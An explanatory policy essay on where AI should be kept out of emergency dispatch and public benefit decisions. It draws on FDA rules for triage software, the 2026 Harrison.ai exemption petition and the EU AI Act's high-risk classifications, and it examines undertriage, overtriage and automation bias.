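# Where AI should be excluded from emergency dispatch and benefit decisions

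## The decisions at stake and what excluding AI from them means

Emergency dispatchers answer calls for help and decide what to send, where, and how fast. Benefit administrators decide who receives public money or publicly funded care, how much, and for how long. Both rely heavily on what people report about themselves, often in distress, and some wrong decisions do harm that no later correction can undo. Call centres and welfare agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work.

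One way to contain the risk is an exclusion, a rule set before use that an AI system may not make or influence a particular decision. Makers of medical devices already set similar limits by stating in the labelling when doctors should not use the device. To write an exclusion for dispatch or benefits, an agency first has to identify the decisions it makes, and a single call or claim involves several.

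### One emergency call

In some places, software already answers calls to emergency services, mostly on non-emergency lines. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported in March 2025 that an AI assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, was handling up to 40% of the calls for service on administrative lines. *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Boulder's police are giving their non-emergency line to an AI agent named Ashley. The known uses on 911, the North American emergency number, are narrower. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) explains that New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no call-taker is free.

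The call-taker then asks questions, usually from a script called a protocol, such as whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. AI can transcribe and translate the answers as they are given, and it is starting to be used with the protocols too. APCO International, a professional association, agreed in June 2026 to bring its protocols into GovWorx's tool CommsCoach ASSIST, according to APCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*.

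The call-taker uses the answers to classify the problem, here as chest pain, and to set a priority. Finland has four levels, with A and B urgent and C and D non-urgent. The next step is to choose a response. Some services send every caller some kind of ambulance, while others refer less urgent callers to a nurse who advises by phone. This referral is a downgrade, meaning any step that gives a caller a slower or lesser response.

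If a call needs an ambulance, a dispatcher chooses which one to send. When none is free, the call waits. During the wait, the patient may get worse or the caller may ring back, and somebody still has to decide whether to move the call up the list.

### One benefit claim

The World Bank's *Digital Delivery Systems for Social Protection* (2025) divides benefit delivery into four phases: assess, enrol, provide and manage. For example, a woman applying for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, fills in a form and uploads a payslip. The agency checks her statements against other records and decides whether she is eligible. In a cash programme, it would also set the amount she receives. The closest equivalent in Medicaid is the range of services covered and the share of the cost she pays herself.

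The agency then reviews her case at intervals. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January 2027, 41 states must review cases every six months for adults who joined through the programme's recent expansion. If she does not reply, or the records no longer show that she qualifies, the agency can suspend or end her cover. A cash programme has one more step, the recovery of overpayments, in which the agency asks for money back. An adverse decision is one that refuses, cuts, suspends or reclaims a benefit.

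In 44 US states, the eligibility system already makes one adverse decision without human involvement. It closes a case on or shortly after the renewal date if no renewal information has come in. Brooks and colleagues treat this separately from AI, and it requires only a simple rule. The system can wrongly close a case when papers have arrived but nobody has processed them, so 38 states now flag papers received through any channel and hold those cases open. Simple rules can cause harm on a large scale. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, the law professor Diane Hoffmann attributes hundreds of thousands of improper removals from Medicaid, in the reviews that began in 2023, to programming errors, flawed data and weak oversight in rule-based systems.

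### How widely agencies use AI

In the newest survey of call centres, which covered 740 emergency communications professionals, 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, as Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* on 3 December. The share actually using it may be lower, because the figure includes centres that are only evaluating a product. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Staffing explains much of the interest. In an earlier survey of 1,379 call-centre staff, described in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, 74% reported open positions. The public may also know little about how its own service uses AI. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds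 Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

For benefits, the closest comparable count covers Medicaid agencies. Between January and March 2026 Brooks and colleagues surveyed officials in every state and the District of Columbia, and all but Florida replied. Twenty-two use AI, 15 of them to support eligibility and enrolment. This is a firmer number than the one for call centres, because it counts agencies that say they use AI now. The tasks are mostly clerical:

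| What the AI does | States |
|---|---|
| Answers questions on the website through a chatbot | 13 |
| Helps eligibility workers find policy information | 7 |
| Reads uploaded documents and extracts data such as income | 5 |
| Transcribes case notes and hearings | 2 |
| Enrols certain newborns or collects new contact details | 2 |
| Improves the matching of data between sources | 1 |

Agencies face considerable pressure to use AI more. From January 2027, many adults will have to prove that they work, or that they are exempt, to keep Medicaid. KFF's *Survey Offers Early Look at States’ Differing Approaches* (2026) names six states that already use AI to help implement the requirement: Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma. Comparable counts are harder to find outside the United States. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, describes governments as cautious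 about AI in social protection and lists client support, back-office automation and fraud detection as the common uses.

### Four ways an output can influence a decision

In the definition of an exclusion, "influence" covers any effect of an AI output on a decision. An output can have such an effect in four ways.

In the plainest case, the AI's output is the decision and no person takes part. In April 2024 an AI system in Monterey County, California, received 9,635 calls and handled 2,920 of them, as general enquiries or non-emergencies, without a call-taker. The figures come from the county's 911 director, in NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a US Commerce Department leaflet that presents the result as a gain in efficiency. It does not report how many of those 2,920 callers turned out to need help, which one would want to know. Among benefit decisions, the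 bots that enrol newborns are a fairly harmless example, because the decision goes in the family's favour.

An output can also be a recommendation. A dispatch tool might propose a priority level that the dispatcher can accept or change. In the seven states where AI helps eligibility workers find policy, a worker may ask whether a certain kind of income counts towards the limit. If the answer settles the claim, the tool has in effect recommended an outcome, even if the agency bought it as a search engine.

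Decisions about queue order are easier to overlook because nobody is refused. NTIA describes callback systems that rank calls that disconnected before anyone could respond. The lowest-ranked caller still gets a call back, but perhaps too late. In a benefit agency, a fraud score can determine which claims an investigator opens first, so two people with identical paperwork can face very different scrutiny.

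Lastly, an AI's output can select what the human sees. CISA reports that Hamilton County, Tennessee, uses software that alerts supervisors to critical incidents when it detects certain keywords. If a caller describes the same emergency in other words, the software may not alert them. In benefit decisions, a caseworker who reads the income figure the AI extracted, and never opens the payslip, is relying on the AI's reading of it. Software that nobody thinks of as AI can have the same effect. If document-reading software fails to register a renewal form in a state with automatic closure, the case could close before any official has looked at it.

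### What an exclusion is not

A ban on the whole system is much broader than excluding AI from one decision. A centre can keep AI out of nurse-line referrals and still let it answer questions about road closures. Machine translation is a harder case, because it affects every decision the dispatcher makes after reading it, including the referral, so an exclusion read literally would rule it out too. Whoever writes the exclusion has to trace each output to the decisions it affects, then either keep it out of the excluded decision or name it as an exception. Leaving this vague would make the exclusion almost worthless, since nearly every tool now sold to call centres affects what somebody sees.

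Excluding AI from a decision means it produces no output on that decision, whereas under a duty of human review it produces an output and a person checks it. The difference matters most when time is short, and it also matters because of automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's suggestion when they should not. A dispatcher who has a few seconds to overrule a suggested priority may be unable to review it well.

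A performance requirement lets a system take part in a decision once it reaches a set score, whereas an exclusion applies whatever the score, until someone with the authority to change it does. Hoffmann makes nearly the same distinction. US federal rules require impact assessments for AI uses that affect rights or safety, but in her account they assume that the agency will go ahead, and they leave a threshold question unanswered: "Should AI be used for this decision at all?" Replacing an exclusion with a strict performance requirement, so that a system could take part if it made fewer mistakes than people do, would require an agreed measure of a mistake. Dispatch does not have one.

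### Undertriage and overtriage

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. It can fail through undertriage, which gives a case a lower priority than its true urgency requires, or overtriage, which gives it a higher one. The ten calls below are invented and use only two priority levels to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Call | What the caller reports | What the crew finds | Priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
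| 1 | Collapsed, not breathing | Urgent: cardiac arrest | High | Correct |
| 2 | Chest pain | Urgent: heart attack | High | Correct |
| 3 | Tired and dizzy | Urgent: heart attack | Low | Undertriage |
| 4 | Chest pain | Not urgent: pulled muscle | High | Overtriage |
| 5 | Car crash | Not urgent: bruises | High | Overtriage |
| 6 | Fainted | Not urgent: recovered | High | Overtriage |
| 7 | Trouble breathing | Not urgent: panic attack | High | Overtriage |
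| 8 | Twisted ankle | Not urgent: sprain | Low | Correct |
| 9 | Back pain for a week | Not urgent: strain | Low | Correct |
| 10 | Ran out of tablets | Not urgent: needs a prescription | Low | Correct |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a dispatcher or system judges calls. The dispatcher got five calls out of ten right. A system that marked every call "low" would get seven right but miss all three people in danger.

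The separate error rates also depend on the denominator. One of the three urgent cases was undertriaged. The four overtriaged calls make up 57% of the seven non-urgent cases, 67% of the six high-priority responses, or 40% of all calls. Published studies use different denominators too. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* puts overtriage at 89%, the share of patients without a need for high priority who got it anyway, and describes this as in line with a Finnish figure of 71%. However, the Finnish figure is a share of high-priority dispatches. On that basis the Norwegian rate would be 62%, since 38% of the patients who received high priority needed it. A Swedish study, *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, divides by all calls. Of 22,345 calls that dispatchers assessed without a nurse, 26.4% were given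 too high a priority and 22.9% too low, compared with the ambulance crew's assessment.

People also disagree about whether overtriage is always a mistake. Calls 2 and 4 sound alike on the phone, so a dispatcher is sensible to send an ambulance at speed to both. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* that a patient who seemed at risk during the call may be found stable only after a trained responder examines them. They also object to a study that merged three priority levels into a single "urgent" group. They oversee the dispatch protocol that the study criticised, so they have a stake in the matter, but their argument seems right to me as far as it goes.

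 The argument still leaves open how many such calls a service can afford.

Dispatchers deliberately lean towards overtriage for safety. The Finnish study *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* found far more overestimation than underestimation, and *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* reports 78% overtriage against 4.6% undertriage. But a high rate of overtriage does not always prevent undertriage. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, cites a helicopter service with 44% overtriage and 20% undertriage. American surgeons have published targets of 5–10% undertriage and 30–50% overtriage for trauma care in the field, but *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* found no such consensus on acceptable rates for medical dispatch.

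The two errors also harm different people. Undertriage harms the caller whose priority is set too low, while overtriage harms whoever needs the ambulance next, and that person isn't in the record of the first call. Barring AI from downgrading calls keeps it from wrongly lowering the priority of the woman in call 3, but doesn't help her if the AI has raised the priority of calls 8 and 9 and the last free ambulance has gone to someone with a sprained ankle.

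## How medical device regulators fix what a device may not do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears each medical device for a stated purpose, and most of the limits on the device follow from that purpose. Since 2018 the agency has applied this approach to AI that sorts patients' scans by urgency, a task similar enough to dispatch for the details to be relevant here.

### From intended use to special controls

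A device's intended use is its maker's statement of what the device is for, who is meant to use it, and on whom. Under FDA's *Device Labeling Guidance #G91-1 (Blue Book Memo)* (1991), reviewers look for the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling, and they can infer it from advertisements or spoken statements rather than relying on the label alone. The agency has since amended the regulation behind that definition. As Klasmeier explains in *FDA Medical Communications and Intended Use* (2023), it now maintains that even accurate scientific speech about an unlisted use can be evidence of intent. If a company labels its triage software as only an information tool, its sales claims can therefore still be evidence that it intends another use.

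The rest of the labelling narrows the intended use, and the memo sets a different standard of evidence for each part:

| Part of the label | What it covers | Evidence the FDA expects |
|---|---|---|
| Indications for use | The patients and conditions the device is for | Valid scientific evidence of meaningful results without unreasonable risk |
| Contraindications | Situations in which nobody should use it | A known hazard whose risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit |
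| Warnings | Serious hazards, and the limits they impose | Reasonable evidence of a link, without proof of cause |
| Precautions | Special care, including for groups without data | For those groups, only the absence of data |

Contraindications are the strictest of these limits and require the strongest evidence of harm. The memo restricts them to "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities". For example, the maker of an implant should not list a reaction to an ingredient unless someone has shown that patients have that reaction. If there are no known contraindications, the label reads "None known". For groups that no study has covered, the label carries a standard caution that safety and effectiveness "have not been established", but doctors may still use the device. Trials are scarce in dispatch and benefits, so an agency that copied the FDA's idea of a contraindication might have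 to wait until people were harmed before it could write one.

The FDA can also require a limitation in a device's labelling without known harm. Many devices reach the market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), which must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. During the review, staff may suspect that people will use the device for something the label does not mention. FDA's *Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices* (2002) applies if the director of the reviewing office finds that this use is reasonably likely and could cause harm. The maker can then redesign the device or accept a limitation among the contraindications, warnings or precautions in its labelling. The maker cannot soften or remove that limitation without a new submission, and later devices that claim equivalence to this one should carry it too.

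This test is based on what could happen, so it suits a field with little data. But the limitation binds only the maker, and a doctor can still use the device in the way the label warns against. Redesign is more reliable, because users cannot make a dispatch tool lower a call's priority if it has no function for doing so.

Special controls are the last tool, and they apply to a whole type of device. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only meet the general rules that apply to all devices, while class III devices need approval before sale. Class II is for devices where the general rules are too weak but the FDA knows enough to write special controls, which are binding conditions such as performance standards or monitoring after sale (Federal Register, 2025). A new kind of device starts in class III automatically and stays there until the FDA moves it.

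### The rule on triage software, clause by clause

In 2017 Viz.ai asked the FDA to classify ContaCT, software that examines brain CT scans for a blocked large vessel, a cause of stroke, and texts a specialist. The FDA put it in class II in February 2018, and the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added the new class to the regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080. The wording was unchanged in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, the government's online text of the rules.

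The rule begins by describing a prescription device, which a licensed practitioner must supervise, that helps prioritize medical images. The device notifies "a designated list of clinicians" that a time-sensitive image is ready for review. The FDA openly permits it to influence queue order in this way.

The device does not mark, highlight or point to any location in the original image, so the radiologist must search the scan without a hint about where to look. It also does not remove cases from the reading queue, so a person still reads every scan, however strongly the software's output suggests that it is normal. This clause does not stop a scan from slipping down the queue when the software alerts a clinician to another one.

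Under the final clause, the software runs alongside the hospital's usual way of working, which stays the default. If the software crashes or misses a blockage, the scan goes through the same steps as in a hospital without the software. The FDA has therefore fixed the default route for every scan, not only those where the software is unsure.

These clauses are phrased as descriptions of the class, not as prohibitions, and a product that does more than they describe falls outside it. Its maker would then need to fit the product into another class, persuade the FDA to create one, or seek full approval in class III. The burden of proof therefore lies with whoever wants the software to do more. The FDA can keep software from removing scans from the queue without anyone having to show that doing so is dangerous.

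When the FDA created the class, it listed five risks:

1. The software fails to flag a scan that shows a problem, and the patient receives the wrong care or receives it late.
2. The software flags some scans, and clinicians reach other patients' scans later as a result.
3. Somebody runs the software on patients it was not meant for, or on images from incompatible equipment, and it sends inappropriate alerts.
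4. The software breaks down and gives no result, a late result or a wrong one.
5. Clinicians treat an alert as a reading of the scan or as help with the diagnosis, which is outside its intended use.

The FDA uses special controls to address all five. Makers must describe the algorithm, including how it affects patient care, and fix their test protocols in advance. They must show that the device provides "effective triage", for example that clinicians review the prioritised images sooner. The test data must include enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each, and the software documentation must include a hazard analysis. The label must state the intended patients and users, the training users need, and the compatible equipment. It must also describe situations in which the device may fail and summarise the test results with their statistical uncertainty.

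The order lists the same measures, certain tests and certain labelling, for all five risks, without matching particular tests to particular risks. This leaves a gap for the second risk. The rule's example of effective triage is a shorter wait for flagged patients, so a device could pass easily while everyone else waits longer, by an amount that depends on how busy the queue is. For one subtype, software that prioritises scans for lesions, FDA's *Product Classification* bases effective triage on accuracy, with a threshold of 95% for the area under the curve. The area under the curve is the chance that the software scores a random scan with the problem above a random scan without it, and it does not directly measure how long any patient waits.

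### Devices that point, and decisions that cannot wait

Triage software may flag which scan a radiologist should open first, but not where to look in it. Medical image analyzers, such as software that marks possible tumours on a mammogram, have almost the opposite limits. Under 21 CFR 892.2070, they may direct a clinician's attention to part of an image, but they may not replace a qualified radiologist's review or recommend a diagnosis. According to the eCFR text, such a device also "is not intended to be used for triage".

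Regulators treat image analyzers and triage software separately, even though the same algorithm might do both jobs, largely because the two must pass different tests. The maker of an analyzer has to show that radiologists read images better with its help, and the maker of triage software has to show that urgent scans get attention sooner. Success in one test is weak evidence of success in the other. An analyzer that marks many harmless spots might still help an attentive radiologist, but it would be a poor guide to which of forty patients to see first. Similarly, a vendor of dispatch software may offer good transcription as a reason to trust the priority its tool suggests, though it is weak evidence that the priority is right.

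US law exempts software that advises clinicians without analysing images or signals from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that a health professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA bases its reasoning on automation bias, which it expects to grow when action is urgent. This bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt came.

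The FDA regulates software for urgent decisions as a medical device, with whatever testing that entails, rather than banning it. Its examples include an alarm for sepsis or stroke and an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. The FDA's guidance is non-binding. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth without settling when a decision counts as time-critical. Paired examples make the boundary somewhat clearer. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape regulation, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA similarly distinguishes care for chronic back pain from care for back pain after an injury.

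None of the examples is a call centre, but a tool that recommended a priority for a caller with chest pain would be hard to distinguish from the stroke-transfer algorithm, and a call-taker has less time than a hospital doctor. The exemption covers only software that advises health professionals, and a call-taker may not count as one. The guidance reserves the term for people whom a state or other body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. Whether or not the FDA ever regulates dispatch tools, its reasoning undercuts the common defence that a human makes the final decision.

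### What evidence stands behind the limits

Limits on a device can come from a trial's results, the absence of some group from the trial, or reasoning about hazards. Little of the triage rule came from trials, as the stroke triage software ContaCT shows. *FDA Establishes Precedent by Approving AI-Powered Stroke Triage Software* (Black, 2018) reports that its maker submitted a retrospective study of 300 CT images. The software detected 87.8% of the blockages, according to the consultancy Innolitics, so about one in eight produced no alert. Imaging Technology News (2018) reported that the software would have notified the specialist sooner in over 95% of cases, by an average of 52 minutes.

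The comparison behind those minutes was indirect. According to Innolitics' *ContaCT*, the maker compared the software's performance in a standalone study with a baseline drawn from past radiology reports. That is decent evidence that the message arrives early but much weaker evidence that patients recover better, and it cannot show how clinicians behave once they are used to the alerts. Much of the safety depends on the default clause, because the one patient in eight without an alert still gets the ordinary reading. This protects patients only if radiologists keep reading unflagged scans as carefully as before, and the FDA's own account of automation bias gives some reason to doubt that they will.

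The product, now called Viz LVO, has a further limit on its label. Clinicians should not use it in place of a full patient evaluation or rely on it "to make or confirm diagnosis", in the wording that Innolitics reproduces. This limit came from reasoning about hazards, and it matches the fifth risk on the FDA's list. A standalone study of the software could not have produced it, because no clinician in such a study relies on the software for a diagnosis.

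Viz ICH, a related product that looks for bleeding in the brain, detected 93% of bleeds and correctly passed over 90% of scans without one, against a goal of 80% for each. Its alerts took about half a minute, compared with an average of 38 minutes under standard care. A few very long waits probably account for much of that average (the standard deviation was 84 minutes). Innolitics notes that the label tells users that images in the mobile app are for information and not for diagnosis. That limit concerns the phone's screen and does not depend on the algorithm's accuracy.

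Limits that reflect who took part in a trial usually appear in the indications. For example, the FDA approved SimpleScreen CRC, a blood test for colorectal cancer, for adults aged 45 and over at average risk. An indication has to rest on evidence from the people it names, so this one may leave out younger adults and those at high risk because the maker did not study them. But 45 is also a common age to begin screening, and the wording does not show which reason applied. Trial results can produce a limit more directly. If most of the evidence shows that a device does not work for a common use, the 1991 memo allows the FDA to require a label statement that evidence of effectiveness is lacking. For triage software, though, study results mostly appear on the label as performance figures.

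The central limits in 892.2080 therefore rest on reasoning about hazards. The FDA's order describes what "may" or "could" go wrong, and it cites no trial in which software took scans out of the queue and patients suffered. This is a reasonable basis for a limit when a wrong guess could kill someone and keeping the limit means that a radiologist reads some normal scans. But as software improves, a limit based on concerns from 2018 may start to do more harm than good, and regulators cannot tell when that happens by reasoning alone. The FDA's arrangement handles this fairly well, because a maker who believes its software can safely clear normal scans can submit evidence and ask for a new classification.

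### The petition to skip the check before sale

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI, asked the FDA to stop requiring premarket notification for four types of these devices, including triage software and image analyzers. To qualify for the exemption, a company would need at least one earlier clearance, which for triage software had to be for another triage device. It would also need a plan for monitoring the device after sale, and transparency and training measures. All the existing special controls would have stayed in force, so the dispute was about who checks that a device stays within its limits, and when.

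Radiologists objected to the request, some more firmly than others. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, reported that its members doubted one clearance proves a company's competence with other organs or kinds of scan. Members also expected the work of checking to fall on hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for it, and thought small practices would have to rely on the makers' assurances. If the FDA granted the request, the College wanted earlier clearances to count only for similar technology. It also wanted public summaries of each device's performance and an independent national registry to track results. It complained that intended use statements for radiology AI have sometimes been vague about who the user is.

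The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition outright. Its argument most relevant to dispatch was that radiology AI can fail silently, including through "inappropriate triage". Unlike a broken scanner, which everyone in the room would notice, a scan that waited two hours too long looks like any other scan.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's view that a clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient even in the processes behind the cleared device. The FDA had put every submission under one product code over several years on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of these submissions came from companies with an earlier authorisation. The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice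 when a change had made a device worse, because the true diagnosis is often unknown until after the software has misled someone. It suggested that companies handle some changes through plans that it approves in advance.

Harrison.ai drew the opposite lesson from the same figure. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argues that if every submission ends up on hold, the FDA should re-examine what it demands, and that American patients go without tools that are routine elsewhere. The figure cannot settle this, because it would look the same whether companies kept submitting poor studies or the agency kept asking for unnecessary ones. Companies do seem able to pass the review. By Carey's count, the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. It also cleared one of Harrison.ai's own triage products, received in late November 2025, on 3 March 2026, while the petition was still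 pending. Those dates do not address the company's stronger complaint, which is about the cost of the studies required before a submission.

The radiologists seem to have the stronger argument about silent failure. Monitoring after sale depends on someone noticing the error and reporting it. According to the College, radiologists who disagree with the software rarely file a report and instead write their own conclusion and move on to the next scan.

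### What carries over to dispatch and benefits

Much of 892.2080 could easily be adapted to a call centre. A tool could alert a dispatcher to a waiting call that looks more urgent than its place in the list. It would not be allowed to take any call off the list, and the ordinary protocol would run alongside it and decide every case the tool did not flag. An agency could also adopt the FDA's burden of proof, so that a vendor who wants its tool to refer callers to a nurse has to provide the evidence, and the agency does not have to prove that the referral is dangerous. The list of five risks needs little rewriting, but an agency should add a test that the FDA left out, by measuring how long callers wait when the tool does not flag them.

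Keeping the usual human process running alongside the AI is harder in dispatch than in radiology. A radiologist eventually reads every scan, with or without an alert, but an ambulance sent to a flagged call is unavailable to the next caller, however carefully a dispatcher follows the protocol. Some centres also turn to AI because nobody is free to answer. The assistant in Monterey County handled calls on its own, with no standard human process running in parallel. An exclusion that makes human handling the default only works if the agency pays for enough staff.

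Another difference is that the FDA examines the label and the tests before a company can sell a device. A call centre or welfare agency that writes its own exclusion has no outside examiner unless it appoints one. A small centre is in much the same position as the small radiology practices that would have to trust the manufacturer.

The medical device model fits benefit decisions least well, because a fraud alert harms the claimant it concerns. An alert about a scan helps the patient, though it makes the people behind her in the queue wait longer. In a welfare office, software that could "notify but never remove" could still send one family after another to an investigator. The equivalent of keeping a patient's scan in the reading queue is to continue a claimant's payment until a person, without the AI's help, has found a reason to stop it.

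## What the law already reserves to people

Before an agency writes exclusions of its own, it needs a list of the limits that already bind it. Legislators wrote few of these with dispatch or benefits in mind, so the list draws on data protection, administrative law and insurance law as well as law on AI. The rules fall into four kinds:

- An outright prohibition bars a use of AI, whatever safeguards surround it.
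- Some rules require a human to make the decision but let software advise.
- Others require a human only if the outcome is adverse, so software may approve a claim but not refuse it.
- Extra duties, such as testing and registration, leave AI free to make or influence the decision once somebody has fulfilled them.

A prohibition fully excludes AI from a decision, so AI may neither make nor influence it. Rules that require a human to decide usually still let AI influence the decision, and an official who signs whatever the software recommends has formally made the decision.

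The law prohibits few uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU law of that name, lists nine banned practices, of which social scoring is the most relevant to benefit decisions. Article 5 of the Act bars anyone from using AI to rate people over time on their social behaviour or personality if the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate harm to them. A welfare office could not, for example, refuse housing aid because software had given the applicant a low score for her behaviour online. The Act also bans emotion recognition, but only in workplaces and education. Software that checks a caller's voice for panic would not be banned, but would be subject to the Act's high-risk rules.

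### High-risk status in the EU

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk systems by use. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to judge whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, sets priorities for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients.

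The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret point 5(a) broadly. They include refusals, which the point does not mention, and decisions about how much someone receives. They also include systems that only approve benefits, because someone who is granted a benefit by mistake can be required to repay it. On that reasoning, the bots that enrol newborns in some US states would probably be high-risk if they ran in Europe.

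High-risk status imposes duties on the maker and the agency but does not forbid any use. The maker must manage risks, control data quality, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 14, those overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The agency must assign competent staff to oversight and tell people that it uses such a system in decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role.

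An agency cannot avoid these duties by having a person make the final decision. The European Commission reasons that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The maker's statement of purpose therefore largely determines the classification, as it does for medical devices.

The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that makers need were not ready. The new date for the uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated this October. By October, the standards bodies had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

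Systems already in use before December 2027 face the duties only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a welfare office that installs fraud-scoring software in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. The 2030 deadline doesn't cover other systems, so a private ambulance company with an older dispatch tool might never face the duties. Until December 2027, an agency in the EU that wants limits on such systems has to find them in other laws or write its own.

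### Where the Commission draws the line

The guidelines are still a draft, and the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a help page for companies, refers to them as "the draft Guidelines". The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide. The final version will not be law, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably use it as a starting point.

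A system can be high-risk, outside the listed uses, or inside them but exempt. The exemption is for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for a later assessment. The maker judges for itself whether its system qualifies. It must still document that judgement and register the system in an EU database, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

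The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's health, finances, reliability or similar traits. Most tools that score claimants therefore do not qualify for it.

The European Commission illustrates the boundaries with dozens of examples, of which these bear most directly on dispatch and benefits:

| What the AI does | Area | Draft classification |
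|---|---|---|
| Transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out keywords | Emergency calls | Outside |
| Listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency | Emergency calls | High-risk |
| Alerts the call-taker that a call still in the queue looks life-threatening | Emergency calls | High-risk |
| Suggests which official or body should assess a claim | Benefits | Outside |
| Flags possible fraud or errors for an official to investigate | Benefits | High-risk |
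| Ranks people for limited hours of home care | Benefits | High-risk |
| Answers an official's legal question about a particular claim | Benefits | High-risk |
| Looks up a fact about the applicant, such as her age | Benefits | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports | Benefits | Exempt |
| Translates an application | Benefits | Exempt |

The Commission's high-risk examples include not only systems that decide alone but also those that recommend decisions or order queues, and some tools that shape what an official sees. Its reasoning on fraud flags is especially useful to anyone drafting an exclusion. A human takes over every flagged case, but the Commission treats the flag as instrumental to the decision because it determines who faces scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

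### Whether the lines hold

Transcribing a call and listening for emergencies are more alike than they seem. Both tools in the Commission's examples pick out keywords, and both might put "chest pain" on the screen. The transcription tool is outside the rules because it does not evaluate or classify the call. A vendor could therefore sell software that highlights alarming words and leaves the call-taker to draw the conclusion, even though the call-taker's attention would go to the same words with either tool.

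A bare transcript is a better candidate for lighter rules, but it can still mislead. The European Commission counts it as an advantage that call-takers need not ask panicked callers to repeat themselves. But asking again also helps call-takers discover that they misheard. If the software transcribes "he can't breathe" as "he can breathe", a call-taker who doesn't ask again may miss the error.

The rules for transcription software are stricter in benefit offices than in emergency dispatch, which seems the wrong way round, because emergency staff have far less time to notice a mistake. Software that transcribes and summarises a conversation with a claimant falls under the rules and needs an exemption, which the Commission grants if the official was present and can check the summary. The maker must document its reasoning and register the system, while the maker of an emergency transcription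 tool has neither duty.

Using AI to choose a case handler is harmless if every handler would examine the claim in the same way. But if one of the possible handlers is a fraud investigator, a tool that assigns cases is in effect flagging claims for fraud. The Commission seems to take a similar view. It classifies as high-risk a tool that helps decide whether an outside body should examine a healthcare application in depth, even when an official makes the referral. An agency could apply this as a test, letting AI route a claim only where every route leads to the same kind of examination.

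#### Summaries

The exemption for summaries of medical reports is the hardest to defend. It applies only if the system does nothing more than summarise and the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Suppose an official has a forty-page file on a disability claim and a one-page summary. If she reads the whole file, the summary saves her little time. If she uses the summary to find the pages that matter, the software has already selected what counts as relevant. The summary could leave out a specialist's remark that the claimant can walk on some days but not on others, without anyone having decided to ignore it.

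Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission denies the narrow-task exemption to software that labels material "useful" or "less useful", ranks it in a way that evaluates it, or hides documents. Summarizing material involves much the same selection without labelling it. Under the draft, makers also cannot avoid high-risk status simply by requiring human involvement, although the type and degree of that involvement can help to show that a task is narrow. For summaries, the exemption depends heavily on how carefully a busy official reads, which the maker cannot control.

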